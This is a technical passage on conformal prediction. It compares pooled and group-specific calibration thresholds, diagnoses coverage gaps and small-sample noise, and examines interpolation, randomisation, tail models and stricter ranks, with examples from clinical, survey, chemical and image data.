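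Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, show how misleading the coverage gap can be when the analyst also has to find the groups. They simulated data with eight features, of which only the first affected how variable the outcome was. One method gave every case the same interval width, so its coverage at individual feature values was off by 9.8 points on average. The other used the true quantiles and covered exactly 90% everywhere. When they clustered 1,500 test cases by their features, the coverage gap over the clusters was 1.6 points for the constant-width method and 1.4 for the true-quantile method, whose gap was entirely noise. The constant-width method's gap was far too low because the clusters mixed cases with high and low values of the first feature, so over-coverage and under-coverage cancelled within each cluster. Naming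 the groups in advance avoids the cancellation problem, at least for coverage of those groups, but doesn't remove the noise.

Searching for the worst region amplifies the noise. Braun and colleagues also tried worst-slab coverage, which is the lowest coverage found across many slices of the feature space, each above a minimum size. It was 79% for the method that covered 90% everywhere.

Their alternative uses cross-validation. A classifier learns from one part of the test data whether coverage at given feature values is above or below the target. The other part is then used to measure how far coverage deviates in the predicted direction. If coverage is perfect, the predicted directions are uninformative and the deviations average to zero. In the same simulation, this estimate was 9.1 points for the bad method and −0.5 for the perfect one. The estimate tends to understate the problem when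 the classifier fails to find the pattern, so a value near zero does not prove that coverage is good. The same method works for groups fixed in advance, with group membership as the only feature.

### Real under-coverage or noise?

Suppose a group has 10 calibration examples and 50 test cases, and its prediction sets contain the true outcome in 41 of those test cases, or 82%. How to interpret this coverage depends on the question being asked.

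A clinic can check whether its current threshold covers too few of the group's patients by treating the threshold as fixed. The number of covered cases is then binomial, with the unknown realised coverage as its probability. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, recommends setting aside an independent audit set and computing an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval. If 41 of 50 audit cases are covered, the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 91%, so the data do not rule out that the threshold meets its target. The binomial calculation applies only if the audit cases were not used to set the threshold, because otherwise the threshold depends on the outcomes meant to test it.

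With many groups, some will appear under-covered by chance. If 100 groups all had true coverage of 90% and 50 audit cases each, about 6 of them would show coverage of 82% or less. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the user can divide the 5% by the number of groups. A group then counts as under-covered only if its sets contain the true outcome in at most 36 of 50 cases, or 72%. With such a strict rule, the user will miss many groups whose true coverage is 80%. Even for a single group without this correction, the user needs roughly 70 audit cases for an 80% chance of detecting true coverage of 80%, and about 250 for the same chance of detecting 85%. If a group has that many spare labelled cases, the user could instead calibrate with them, which would make the group's threshold much more stable.

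A developer may instead want to know whether 82% coverage points to a software fault, a change in the data, or ordinary bad luck in calibration. The right comparison is the beta-binomial distribution, which gives a 17% chance of covering 41 or fewer of 50 test cases when the group has 10 calibration cases, so the result is unremarkable. Real faults can easily go unnoticed amid this much variation. Ramos and colleagues calculate that if prediction errors are normally distributed and become 10% larger after calibration, coverage falls by about three points, which is less than one standard deviation of realised coverage for a group with 50 calibration cases.

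Repeating the coverage check helps to find software faults. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest splitting the data at random into calibration and test sets many times and averaging the measured coverage. Over R splits, the standard deviation of the average is that of a single split divided by √R. With 10 calibration examples, 50 test points and 100 splits, it is 0.9 percentage points. The average should be compared with k/(n_g+1), here 90.9%, rather than the 90% target, so an average of 88% would be about three standard deviations too low. A good average shows that the procedure works as intended over many splits, but the threshold the clinic uses may still give low coverage.

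## One shared threshold against separate thresholds

A pooled threshold avoids most of the noise of separate ones. A clinic with 10 young patients and 990 older ones in its calibration set would use all 1,000 scores to set the threshold for young patients, instead of only 10. But if the groups' score distributions differ, some groups get too little coverage, and more data won't fix that.

### Two groups with exponential scores

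Suppose that 90% of cases belong to group A and 10% to group B, and that scores are exponential with mean 1 in A and mean 2 in B. To cover 90% of each group, A needs a threshold of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 and B needs 2 ln 10 ≈ 4.61. With unlimited data, the pooled threshold q is the value that 10% of all scores exceed:

0.9 · e^(−q) + 0.1 · e^(−q/2) = 0.1.

With u = e^(−q/2), the shared threshold q satisfies 0.9u² + 0.1u = 0.1. The positive solution is u ≈ 0.282, so q ≈ 2.53. This threshold covers 1 − u² = 92.0% of A but only 1 − u = 71.8% of B.

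If B has its own threshold, set from 10 calibration examples, its expected coverage is 90.9%, with a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points, as calculated earlier. The threshold is 27% too high on average, at 5.86 instead of 4.61. B's coverage falls below the 71.8% it gets under pooling in only 0.718^10, or 3.6%, of calibration sets.

Using one shared threshold barely reduces the average interval width here. With unlimited data, the average threshold over the whole population is 2.53 either way, because separate thresholds narrow A's intervals and widen B's. With 90 calibration examples from A and 10 from B, separate thresholds average 2.71, which is 7% higher.

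The comparison changes if the groups are more alike. One can measure each method by how far B's coverage lies from 90% on average, in either direction. The last column of this table shows how much larger B's mean score must be than A's before a pooled threshold, even with unlimited data, misses by as much as a separate one:

| Calibration examples in B | Average miss, separate threshold | Break-even difference in mean score |
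|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 points | 32% |
| 20 | 5.0 | 24% |
| 50 | 3.3 | 16% |
| 100 | 2.4 | 12% |

If B's errors are 10% larger than A's, the pooled threshold is closer to the target even when B has 100 examples. Differences near break-even are hard to detect, because the standard error of a mean estimated from 10 exponential scores is 32% of that mean, and with 100 scores it is 10%. So a user with few examples from a group can't tell from those alone which method is better for it, unless the difference is large.

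### A limit that more data cannot remove

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*, prove general versions of what happens in this example. Let p_g be group g's share of the population and ε_g its coverage under the pooled threshold minus the target. Overall coverage is the average of the groups' coverages, weighted by their shares. With unlimited data and continuous scores it equals the target exactly, so the deviations cancel:

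Σ p_g · ε_g = 0.

They call this a conservation law. In the example, A's surplus of 2.0 points and B's shortfall of 18.2 points balance because A is nine times as large as B.

The same accounting limits how low a group's coverage can fall. If every error falls in a group with share p, that group's coverage is 1 − α/p. At a 90% target, coverage can't drop below 80% in a group that makes up half the population, but it can drop to zero in a group that makes up a tenth or less, like the patients under 25 in the clinic example.

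Gao and colleagues also show how large the deviations must be at a minimum. Let q_g be the threshold that gives group g exactly the target coverage. Using the pooled threshold q instead changes the group's coverage by the share of its scores that lie between q and q_g. That share is at least the distance between the two thresholds times m_g, the lowest density of the group's scores in between. Squaring and averaging over the population leads to

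√(Σ p_g · ε_g²) ≥ m_eff · σ_Δ,

where σ_Δ is the standard deviation of the q_g across the population and m_eff is a root-mean-square average of the m_g that gives more weight to groups far from the pooled threshold. In the two-group example, σ_Δ is 0.69 and m_eff is 0.054, so the bound is 3.7 points. The actual value is 6.1 points. The bound is loose because it uses the lowest density over the whole distance, but it contains no sample size, so it holds however large the calibration set is.

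The bound depends on the conformity score. If the user could divide every error by the typical error of its group, A and B would have the same score distribution and a pooled threshold would suit both. The difficulty would then be estimating each group's typical error, which also takes data from that group.

Group B remains harder to predict than A under separate thresholds, and with the correct thresholds its intervals are twice as wide. Gao and colleagues prove that equal coverage and equal expected set size are generally incompatible when groups differ in this way. Romano and colleagues consider the wider intervals useful information, but Gao and colleagues cite experiments with human participants in which equal coverage could make the resulting decisions less fair and equal set size could make them fairer.

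### When the groups depend on features

Separate thresholds work well when every group is large. Romano and colleagues predicted how much medical care 15,656 people in a US survey had used, on a logarithmic scale, with more than 2,000 calibration scores each for white and non-white respondents. With a pooled threshold and a 90% target, the intervals covered 92.0% of non-white and 87.1% of white respondents, and all had a length of 2.91. Separate thresholds on one shared model brought coverage to 90.4% for non-white and 90.2% for white respondents. The average length was 2.74 for non-white and 3.15 for white respondents, or about 2.90 overall, so the correction did not make the intervals longer on average.

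A better score achieved almost as much as separate thresholds. When Romano and colleagues used conformalized quantile regression with one pooled threshold, the intervals covered 90.5% of non-white and 89.4% of white respondents.

In some datasets, a pooled threshold leaves little deviation from target coverage to correct. Gao and colleagues predicted people's professions from short biographies and compared men with women. Under the pooled threshold, the root-mean-square deviation from target coverage was 0.15 percentage points, about what test noise alone would produce with their 79,397 test cases. Across ten genres of text in a language-understanding dataset, the deviation was 1.5 percentage points. With separate thresholds, each genre would need about 400 calibration examples for coverage to vary that little.

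Medical data can combine large differences with tiny groups. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, forecast markers of Alzheimer's disease for 400 participants in a long-running US study, with only about 73 people in each calibration set. They named the high-risk groups before looking at coverage. At a 90% target:

| High-risk group | Pooled threshold | Separate threshold |
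|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 86.7% | 55.6% |
| Diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease | 89.1% | 70.9% |
| Severe symptoms (CDR-SB score above 4) | 82.5% | 77.5% |

The separate thresholds did very poorly, but Zhong and colleagues had replaced every infinite threshold with the group's largest score because they considered an infinite interval useless at the bedside. This gives up the coverage guarantee. For example, a threshold from a single calibration score covers only half of new cases on average. Over 1,346 small cells at a 95% target, the average difference between measured coverage and the formula k/(n_g+1) was 0.2 points. The percentages in the table come from only 40 to 55 test visits per group, so each is uncertain by several points, but shortfalls of 19 and 34 points are too large to be noise.

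Zhong and colleagues found that under the pooled threshold, coverage was lower in groups whose own quantile was high relative to the pooled one, with a correlation of −0.83 across 90 larger cells. They also point out that raising the coverage target makes separate thresholds harder to use but tends to reduce the shortfall under pooling. Going from 90% to 95% increases the minimum group size for a finite threshold from 9 to 19. In the exponential example, the same change reduces B's shortfall from 18.2 to 13.7 percentage points, but B's error rate rises from 2.8 to 3.7 times the promised rate.

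### The survey study

The opinion survey that Rafe and Das analysed falls between these cases, with 12 groups of 32 to 355 calibration respondents. Their most accurate model, which uses boosted decision trees, gave these results over 100 random splits, with respondents weighted to represent the US population:

| Measure | Pooled threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Overall coverage | 90.5% | 90.8% |
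| Average set size, out of 5 answers | 3.24 | 3.28 |
| Lowest group average | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Highest group average | 92.3% | 93.5% |
| Best minus worst group within a split, averaged over splits | 13.5 points | 14.7 points |

Rafe and Das emphasise the last row and conclude that separate thresholds do not reliably fix unequal coverage. Separate thresholds do better in the two rows above it, where they reduce the spread between group averages from 5.6 to 3.8 points and raise the lowest average almost to the target.

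Noise explains the contradiction. Averaging a group's coverage over 100 splits removes most of the noise and leaves the systematic error. The last row is calculated by picking the best and worst group within each split before averaging, so the noise can't cancel. The test groups are about as small as the calibration groups, so even if each had a true coverage of exactly 90%, independent sampling would produce a gap of roughly 12 points between the best and the worst. Without survey weights, the measured gap under the pooled threshold was 11.5 points. The separate thresholds corrected most of the systematic under-coverage but added variation between calibration sets.

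The gap also widened for a neural network and an ordered logistic regression. It narrowed, from 13.8 to 10.9 points, for a baseline that ignores all features and gives everyone the same probabilities. This may be because of how Rafe and Das split the data. The baseline's scores depend only on a respondent's answer and a random tie-breaker, and each group's calibration and test sets had nearly the same mix of answers by design, which removes much of the noise that normally affects separate thresholds. This seems more likely than Rafe and Das's suggestion that the baseline's scores are distributed similarly in every group, because separate thresholds would then have nothing to correct. Rafe and Das also tried moving each group's threshold part of the way towards the pooled one, which left the gap for the boosted trees at 13.3 points, about the same as under pooling.

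### When the groups are labels

If groups depend on features, a group's threshold affects only its own members. An infinite threshold for patients under 25 makes their intervals useless and leaves everyone else's unchanged.

Labels are different because the procedure tests every candidate label for every new case. A label's threshold therefore determines how often that label enters the set, both when it is true and when it is false. If the threshold is infinite, the condition s(x, y) ≤ q_y holds for any x, so the label enters every set. A clinic with only eight calibration scans of a rare tumour would have to list that tumour for every patient, even those with clear scans.

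Under-coverage is also harder to deal with when the clinic can't identify the affected patients in advance. It can warn doctors that its intervals are unreliable for patients under 25, but it can't single out patients with a rare disease if it doesn't yet know who has it.

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, measured the damage in four datasets of chemical compounds, each with two labels. The table adds the lowest coverage that the rare label could have if overall coverage were exactly 90%, from the formula 1 − α/p:

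| Prediction task | Share of rare label | Lowest possible coverage | Pooled | Separate | Average set size, pooled → separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks an enzyme (BACE) | 46% | 78% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 → 1.23 |
| Enters the brain (BBBP) | 23% | 57% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 → 1.26 |
| Triggers a stress response (Tox21) | 16% | 38% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 → 1.49 |
| Fails trials for toxicity (ClinTox) | 8% | 0% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 → 1.75 |

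In the stress-response task, nearly all the errors fell on the rare label, so its coverage was about as low as it could be. Rarity alone doesn't cause this, because a pooled threshold would give a rare label 90% coverage if its scores had the same distribution as the common label's. But a model trained on few examples of a label often gives it a low probability even when it is true. Because the label makes up a small share of the data, its coverage can then fall far below 90% while overall coverage stays near 90%.

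Separate thresholds restored coverage in every task but produced larger sets. In the trial-toxicity task, the average set size was 1.75, so at least three quarters of the sets contained both labels and ruled nothing out. The rare label in that task had only about 28 calibration compounds. With exactly 28, rounding alone puts expected coverage at 93.1%, which accounts for part of the overshoot to 94.6%.

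### Hundreds of labels

Ding and colleagues ran the original experiment on separate thresholds for many labels. They used four image datasets with 100 to 1,000 labels, a 90% coverage target, and calibration sets averaging 10 to 150 examples per label. They repeated each setting on ten random splits.

Even with a large calibration set, coverage under the pooled threshold varied widely between labels. With 50,000 examples from ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, overall coverage was 89.8%. But the prediction sets included "water jug" for only 50.8% of the pictures of water jugs, compared with 99.2% for "flamingo" and pictures of flamingos.

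The next table compares the two methods when the score is one minus the predicted probability. Each cell gives the coverage gap in percentage points, followed by the average set size. The pooled results hardly changed with the size of the calibration set, so the table shows them in a single column.

| Dataset (labels) | Pooled | Separate, 10 per label | 20 per label | 50 per label | 75 per label |
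|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000) | 5.2; 1.9 | 7.7; 354.4 | 5.4; 23.0 | 3.4; 5.1 | 2.8; 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 4.0; 8.1 | 7.6; 47.2 | 5.6; 19.3 | 3.8; 11.9 | 3.2; 10.8 |
| Places365 (365) | 4.5; 6.9 | 7.6; 136.5 | 5.4; 18.0 | 3.5; 10.1 | 3.0; 9.3 |
| iNaturalist (663) | 7.0; 3.1 | 8.7; 469.4 | 7.8; 364.0 | 5.8; 148.7 | 4.8; 55.3 |

Most of the 354 labels in the average ImageNet set are there because their thresholds are infinite. The calibration examples were sampled at random, so the number per label varied. With an average of 10, about 330 of the 1,000 labels get eight or fewer examples, which makes their thresholds infinite and puts them in every set.

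Infinite thresholds also account for much of the coverage gap. A label with an infinite threshold has 100% coverage, which counts as a 10-point error. The Beta law gives an average error of about 6.4 points for the remaining labels. The expected gap across all labels is then 7.6 points, and the three datasets with roughly balanced labels had gaps of 7.6 to 7.7. The small sample size alone would therefore produce almost exactly the gap seen with separate thresholds, and much of that gap is over-coverage.

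With an average of 20 calibration examples per label, only about two labels in a thousand should have an infinite threshold if the labels are equally common, yet the average ImageNet set still contains 23 labels. Nearly 40% of labels have between 9 and 18 examples, so their threshold is their largest calibration score. A single picture that the model badly misjudges can push that score close to 1, and the label then enters many sets. In iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, some labels are much rarer than others, so many labels have too few examples even when the average is 75, and the sets still contain 55 labels on average.

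On ImageNet, separate thresholds start to give a smaller coverage gap than the pooled threshold somewhere between 20 and 50 examples per label. The crossover depends on how much the labels' score distributions differ, as in the two-group example. With APS, a score designed to make coverage more even across inputs, the pooled gap on ImageNet is 2.6 points, and separate thresholds are still slightly worse at 75 examples per label, with a gap of 2.9. However, APS also makes the pooled prediction sets much larger, with about 26 labels instead of 1.9.

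Ding and colleagues recommend the pooled threshold when most labels have fewer than about 10 examples. They consider separate thresholds a good choice when even the rarest label has at least 100. For much of the range in between, they favour grouping similar labels into clusters and using one threshold per cluster.

Many real collections fall below the bottom of that range. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) studies photographs of 1,081 plant species and a wildlife collection with 8,142 species. Training uses most pictures of the rare species, and according to *Predicted Class Correction*, the median species has three held-out examples in the plant collection and two in the wildlife collection. At a 90% target, at least half the species therefore have an infinite threshold, so every prediction set would list more than 500 plants or more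 than 4,000 wildlife species. The pooled threshold gives short lists, but they often leave out the rare plants, which include most of the threatened species that conservationists particularly want to find.

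## Choosing a different rank or value from a group's scores

Instead of pooling, a user can keep separate thresholds and change which value to take from each group's scores. A threshold slightly below the corrected rank removes the over-coverage that comes from rounding. A higher threshold makes it less likely that one unlucky calibration set leaves the group badly under-covered. Neither change needs more data or another group's scores, but they conflict because one lowers the threshold and the other raises it.

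### Interpolating between two scores

Let h = (n_g+1)(1−α), the corrected rank before rounding. In a group of 18 at a 90% target, h is 17.1. The corrected rank is therefore 18, the largest score, and expected coverage is 94.7%. Interpolation goes only a tenth of the way from the 17th score to the 18th. In general, if j is h rounded down and w = h − j is the remainder,

interpolated threshold = (1−w) · S₍ⱼ₎ + w · S₍ⱼ₊₁₎,

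where S₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th smallest score in the group.

If the scores are exponential with mean 1, interpolation lowers the average threshold in the group of 18 from 3.495 to 2.595. With absolute errors as scores, the intervals become 26% narrower on average, and expected coverage is 90.4%. The reduction is smaller for most group sizes. In a group of 20, h is 18.9, just below 19, so interpolation narrows the intervals by only 2%. In groups of 9, 19 or 29, h is a whole number, so interpolation changes nothing.

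The expected coverage of an interpolated threshold depends on the shape of F, the function that gives the share of scores at or below a value. If F is a straight line, as it is for uniform scores, expected coverage is exactly the target, 1−α. In the upper tail of absolute errors, F usually flattens as the score grows. It then lies above the straight line between any two of its points in that tail, so expected coverage is at least 1−α.

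Expected coverage falls below the target when scores crowd towards an upper limit, as those of a badly modelled label can. The shortfall is often tiny. For a mirror image of the exponential distribution, a group of 18 has an expected coverage of 89.97%.

Without any assumption about the shape of the score distribution, the interpolated threshold has a weaker guarantee. It is never below the j-th score, so expected coverage is at least j/(n_g+1), which is w/(n_g+1) below the target. The worst-case expected coverage is 89.5% for a group of 18 and 85.7% for a group of 20.

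NumPy computes this threshold with its "weibull" option, not its default. If the group is too small for a finite threshold, the "weibull" option returns the largest score without a warning, so the user has to check the group's size separately.

### Modified p-values

Part of the literature treats the same problem in terms of p-values. The conformal p-value of a candidate outcome is

p = (1 + number of the group's calibration scores at or above the candidate's score) / (n_g+1),

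and the prediction set contains every outcome with p above α. This gives the same set as the corrected rank. With 18 scores, p can only be 1/19, 2/19 and so on, which is the same rounding problem in another form.

In *Modifications to p-Values of Conformal Predictors*, Carlsson, Ahlberg and colleagues (2015) propose two modified p-values that are less conservative with few calibration examples. One, the interpolated p-value, had error rates close to the requested ones in their numerical experiments. Both versions converge to the original p-value as the calibration set grows, but this large-sample result doesn't justify using the interpolated p-value for a group of 18. The support for that comes from the experiments and from arguments about the shape of F like the one above.

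In *Handling Small Calibration Sets in Mondrian Inductive Conformal Regressors*, Johansson, Ahlberg and colleagues (2015) compared the standard threshold with interpolation, using regression trees on 30 datasets. For groups too small to have a finite threshold, they also tested extrapolation beyond the largest scores. Interpolation gave narrower intervals and kept error rates near the target. Extrapolation often produced intervals that missed too many outcomes.

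The shape of F can explain both results. For uniform scores, a straight line is again correct as long as it stays within their range. When F flattens, a line through two points on the curve lies below it between the points and above it beyond them, so interpolation tends to give too much coverage and extrapolation too little. For example, in a group of five with a 90% target, h is 5.4, and linear extrapolation sets the threshold above the largest score by 0.4 times the gap between the two largest. With exponential scores, this threshold covers 86.1% on average, compared with 83.3% for the largest score itself.

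### Choosing between ranks at random

A random choice between the two neighbouring ranks gives exact expected coverage for any continuous distribution. The user takes rank j+1 with probability w and rank j otherwise. Expected coverage is then

(1−w) · j/(n_g+1) + w · (j+1)/(n_g+1) = h/(n_g+1) = 1−α.

In the group of 18, the threshold is the 17th score nine times out of ten and the 18th otherwise.

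The p-value version adds a random number τ, uniform between 0 and 1, which spreads each p-value evenly over its step:

p = (number of scores above the candidate's + τ · (1 + number equal to it)) / (n_g+1).

For the true outcome, p is then uniform, so it is at or below α with probability exactly α, even when scores tie. *Conformal Predictive Distribution Trees* (Johansson, Löfström and Boström, 2023) uses a τ of this kind in a method that predicts a whole distribution for a numerical outcome.

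Randomisation also works in groups below the minimum size, but it makes some intervals infinite. With eight scores and a 90% target, h is 8.1, so the threshold is the largest score with probability 90% and infinite with probability 10%. With five scores, it is infinite with probability 40%. Expected coverage is exactly 90% in both cases, because the infinite intervals offset the finite ones, whose expected coverage is below 90%.

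If the software makes a new random choice for each patient, two patients with identical scans can receive different prediction sets, and a doctor who dislikes a set can run the program again. Making one random choice at calibration avoids this, but that single draw then sets the threshold for the whole group. Interpolating between the two scores avoids both problems and gives the same average threshold, because it uses the same weights. When F flattens towards the top, interpolation covers slightly more at the same average width, and randomisation's only advantage is a proof that needs no assumption about the shape of F.

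Another way to avoid rounding is to choose the size of the calibration set. In the 2023 study's experiments, the size was always one less than a multiple of 100, so (n+1)α was a whole number for every whole-percentage target. A user with 28 examples from a group could calibrate with 19 of them and use the other nine to fit the model. But the smaller calibration set raises the standard deviation of coverage to 6.5 percentage points, from 4.6 at the corrected rank with all 28 examples.

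All of these methods remove a margin of safety. In the group of 18, rounding up to the largest score leaves a 15% chance that realised coverage is below 90% and a 1.8% chance that it is below 80%. Choosing once at random between the 17th and 18th scores raises these chances to 42% and 9%, much like those for a group of 19 at its corrected rank. This is acceptable for a user who cares mainly about average width, but a clinic that calibrates once and keeps its thresholds for years may be better off rounding up.

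### Tail models for very small groups

When a group has too few scores for a finite threshold at the corrected rank, setting a finite one requires an assumption about scores larger than any observed so far. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) takes this assumption from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to study rare events such as extreme floods and financial losses. The paper aims to provide finite intervals at very high targets, such as 99.99%, but the same problem arises with a 90% target and eight scores.

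The method chooses a high level u inside the data and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the scores above it. For s above u, the model is

P(S > s) ≈ P(S > u) · (1 + ξ(s−u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ determines how far the scores spread beyond u, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail, the limit at zero gives an exponential one, and a negative ξ implies a largest possible score. Solving for the score that a share α exceeds gives the threshold

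q = u + (σ/ξ) · [(P(S > u)/α)^ξ − 1].

Mathematical theory justifies this form for a wide range of distributions, but only in the limit as u approaches the upper end of the scores. At any fixed u, the form is an approximation, and the user also has to estimate σ and ξ from the few scores above u.

Pasche and colleagues simulated calibration sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples with coverage targets between 99.9% and 99.999%. They set the tail threshold u at the 95th percentile, so even the smallest sets had 50 scores for fitting the tail. Using the fitted quantile directly gave too little coverage with small calibration sets, so they use an upper confidence bound for a quantile. If a bound U exceeds the true (1−α₁) quantile with probability at least 1−α₂, overall coverage is at least (1−α₁)(1−α₂), because U covers at least 1−α₁ of new cases whenever it exceeds that quantile. For a 90% target,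 both factors can be set to √0.9, which means finding a 94.9% confidence bound for the 94.9% quantile.

The bound corrected most of the under-coverage. Pasche and colleagues recommend computing it from the profile likelihood, which measures how well each possible value of the quantile fits the data. When the base predictions were the true quantiles, this version's average coverage reached the target in every simulated setting. In the most extreme setting, with 1,000 examples and a 99.999% target, the calculation failed numerically in 85% of runs. Pasche and colleagues suggest bootstrap resampling as a fallback, although its coverage was slightly too low at the highest targets.

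They also forecast the next day's flow of the river Aare in Bern, calibrating on ten years of daily data, weighted by season, and testing on 38 years. At the 99.99% target, ordinary conformal intervals were infinite, while the extreme-value intervals were finite and met the target with every forecasting model they tried.

None of these results applies directly to a group of eight. The top 5% of eight scores is less than one score, so the analyst would have to fit the distribution to nearly all the data. That means assuming a shape for the whole distribution, an assumption that the limit theorem does not support.

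A best case shows how much estimation error alone matters. Suppose that the eight scores really are exponential, and that the analyst knows this and has to estimate only their mean. Multiplying the sample mean by ln 10 ≈ 2.303 gives the natural estimate of the 90% quantile. Its expected coverage is

1 − (1 + ln 10/8)^(−8) = 86.8%,

which is lower than the 88.9% that the largest of the eight scores would give. The product rule with an exact confidence bound for the mean raises the multiplier to about 5.93 and expected coverage to 98.8%. A multiplier of 2.67 would give exactly 90%, so the bound makes the intervals more than twice as wide as necessary. Pasche and colleagues likewise found their bounds too cautious at the lower end of their targets.

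The multiplier of 2.67 gives a finite threshold that is on average only 16% above the true quantile. But its guarantee depends entirely on the scores following an exponential distribution, and eight scores are too few to tell whether the true tail is heavier.

### A stricter rank

In larger groups, a user can protect against an unlucky calibration set by taking a higher-ranked score. The aim is that realised coverage C reaches the target with a chosen confidence 1−δ:

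P(C ≥ 1−α) ≥ 1−δ.

Here the probability refers only to the draw of the calibration set. Computer scientists call this a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct".

By the Beta law, the chance that rank k falls short is the chance that at least k of the group's scores lie below the true quantile. The user therefore needs the smallest k for which

sum over i from k to n_g of (n_g choose i) · (1−α)^i · α^(n_g−i) ≤ δ.

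Take a group of 50 with a 90% target and δ = 0.05. On average, five of the 50 scores lie above the true 90% quantile. The corrected rank is 46, which falls short if no more than four scores lie above it, and this happens in 43% of calibration sets. A threshold at rank 48 falls short if no more than two do, which still has a probability of 11%. At rank 49, the shortfall requires at most one score above the quantile. The probability is

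0.9⁵⁰ + 50 · 0.1 · 0.9⁴⁹ = 0.034.

The stricter rank is therefore 49, with an expected coverage of 49/51, or 96.1%. Rank 49 is also needed for δ = 0.10, because rank 48 doesn't meet that standard either.

For 95% confidence at a 90% target, the ranks are:

| n_g | Corrected rank | Stricter rank | Expected coverage at stricter rank | Added average width, exponential scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 27 | 29 | 96.7% | 61% |
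| 50 | 46 | 49 | 96.1% | 45% |
| 100 | 91 | 96 | 95.0% | 32% |
| 200 | 181 | 188 | 93.5% | 19% |
| 500 | 451 | 462 | 92.2% | 11% |

The last column assumes that the scores are absolute errors. Unlike expected coverage, its values depend heavily on the tail of the score distribution. In a group of 50, the stricter rank widens the intervals by 7% if scores are uniform, but by 83% if the share of scores above s is 1/s². A user can therefore calculate the protection from a stricter rank in advance, but needs the data to find out how much wider the intervals will be.

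The stricter rank has a larger coverage gap than the corrected rank because the gap counts over-coverage as an error. In groups of 50, with unlimited test data, the expected gap rises from 3.3 points with the corrected rank to 6.2 with the stricter one. Comparing methods by coverage gap would therefore favour the corrected rank, even though it leaves far more groups under-covered.

### Minimum sizes and tolerance limits

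If even the largest score is not high enough, no finite threshold from the group's own data can give the guarantee for every distribution. The largest score covers less than 1−α when all n_g scores lie below the true quantile, which has probability (1−α)^n_g. A finite threshold therefore requires

(1−α)^n_g ≤ δ, or n_g ≥ ln δ / ln(1−α).

At a 90% target and 95% confidence, this gives 28.4, so the group needs at least 29 examples. Lowering the confidence to 90% reduces the minimum to 22.

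A guarantee for many groups at once needs more. The chance that at least one of 100 groups falls short is at most the sum of their individual chances, a rule known as the union bound. To keep that sum at 5%, each group gets δ = 0.0005:

| Target | Finite threshold with the ordinary guarantee | 95% confidence for one group | 95% confidence for 100 groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 | 73 |
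| 95% | 19 | 59 | 149 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 | 757 |

The union bound is only slightly conservative here. If the groups' calibration scores are independent, an exact calculation lowers the first entry in the last column only from 73 to 72.

Requiring all 100 groups to succeed together widens the intervals substantially, even in groups well above the minimum size. With 100 examples per group, the threshold moves to the 99th score. Expected coverage is then 98.0%, and with exponential scores the intervals are 78% wider than at the corrected rank. A user might accept a few failures instead of none. In 100 groups of 50 examples each, the expected number of groups below 90% coverage is 43 at the corrected rank and between three and four at rank 49.

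These calculations are much older than conformal prediction. Statisticians call such a threshold an upper tolerance limit, meaning a value that, with a stated confidence, exceeds at least a stated share of a population. In 1941, Samuel Wilks worked out the sample sizes needed for limits based on ranked observations. Nuclear engineers use the 59 in the table when they run a reactor simulation 59 times and take the worst result as a limit for 95% of cases with 95% confidence. Choosing a conformal threshold this way applies the same reasoning to a model's errors.

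### Two recent proposals for small samples

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* proposes this kind of guarantee for engineering models that replace slow physical simulations. Such models may need separate error margins for different regions of an aircraft, and some regions have little data. The user chooses a minimum coverage and a confidence level, and the accompanying software finds the rank. It can also calculate the coverage that an existing threshold reaches with a given confidence.

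The tests drew simulated errors from a normal distribution folded at zero. In 10,000 simulated calibrations with 100 scores each, about 10% of ordinary thresholds covered less than 86% of new cases. The stricter rank shifted the whole distribution of coverage upwards, as the Beta law predicts. The paper argues that the method is especially useful for setting separate thresholds by region, but it does not test this.

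The equation for the rank, as printed in the paper, sets the probability that coverage falls below the minimum to the confidence level, when it should be one minus that level. With 100 scores, a 90% minimum and 95% confidence, the printed equation gives rank 86 instead of 96, and coverage then falls below 90% in about 93% of calibrations.

Zwart calls essentially the same calculation the Small-Sample Beta Correction and adds a version for a limited number of future cases, such as a clinic's next 100 patients. This version uses the beta-binomial distribution to choose a rank at which measured coverage over those cases reaches the target with the chosen confidence.

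In a million simulated calibrations with 50 scores, a 90% target and 90% confidence, the correction moved the rank from 46 to 49. Coverage over the next 100 cases fell below 90% in 4.8% of simulations with the correction, compared with 39.6% without it. With 100 scores, the correction reduced that share from 40.8% to 9.6%.

The correction stays large even when calibration data are plentiful, because the window covers only 100 future cases. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from those cases, and more calibration data can't reduce it. With 500 scores, the corrected rank is 451 and this version chooses 467. Realised coverage is then below 90% in 0.5% of calibrations, far fewer than the requested 10%. The Beta version gives narrower sets and is better suited to a user who wants good coverage over a long period.

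Zwart also compared the correction with a general-purpose bound on the error of an estimated distribution, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality. In the form that Zwart used, it needs 150 scores to support a 90% target with 90% confidence, whereas the exact calculation needs 22. On twelve chemical toxicity tests with two labels each, and separate thresholds for the labels, the average set sizes were:

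| Method | Average set size, out of 2 labels |
|---|---|
| Corrected rank | 1.41 |
| Small-Sample Beta Correction | 1.54 |
| General-purpose bound | 1.78 |

An average of 1.54 means that at least 54% of the sets contain both labels and so rule nothing out, compared with at least 41% at the corrected rank. The general-purpose bound produces larger sets because it uses less information about how ranked scores behave, and its guarantee is no stronger.

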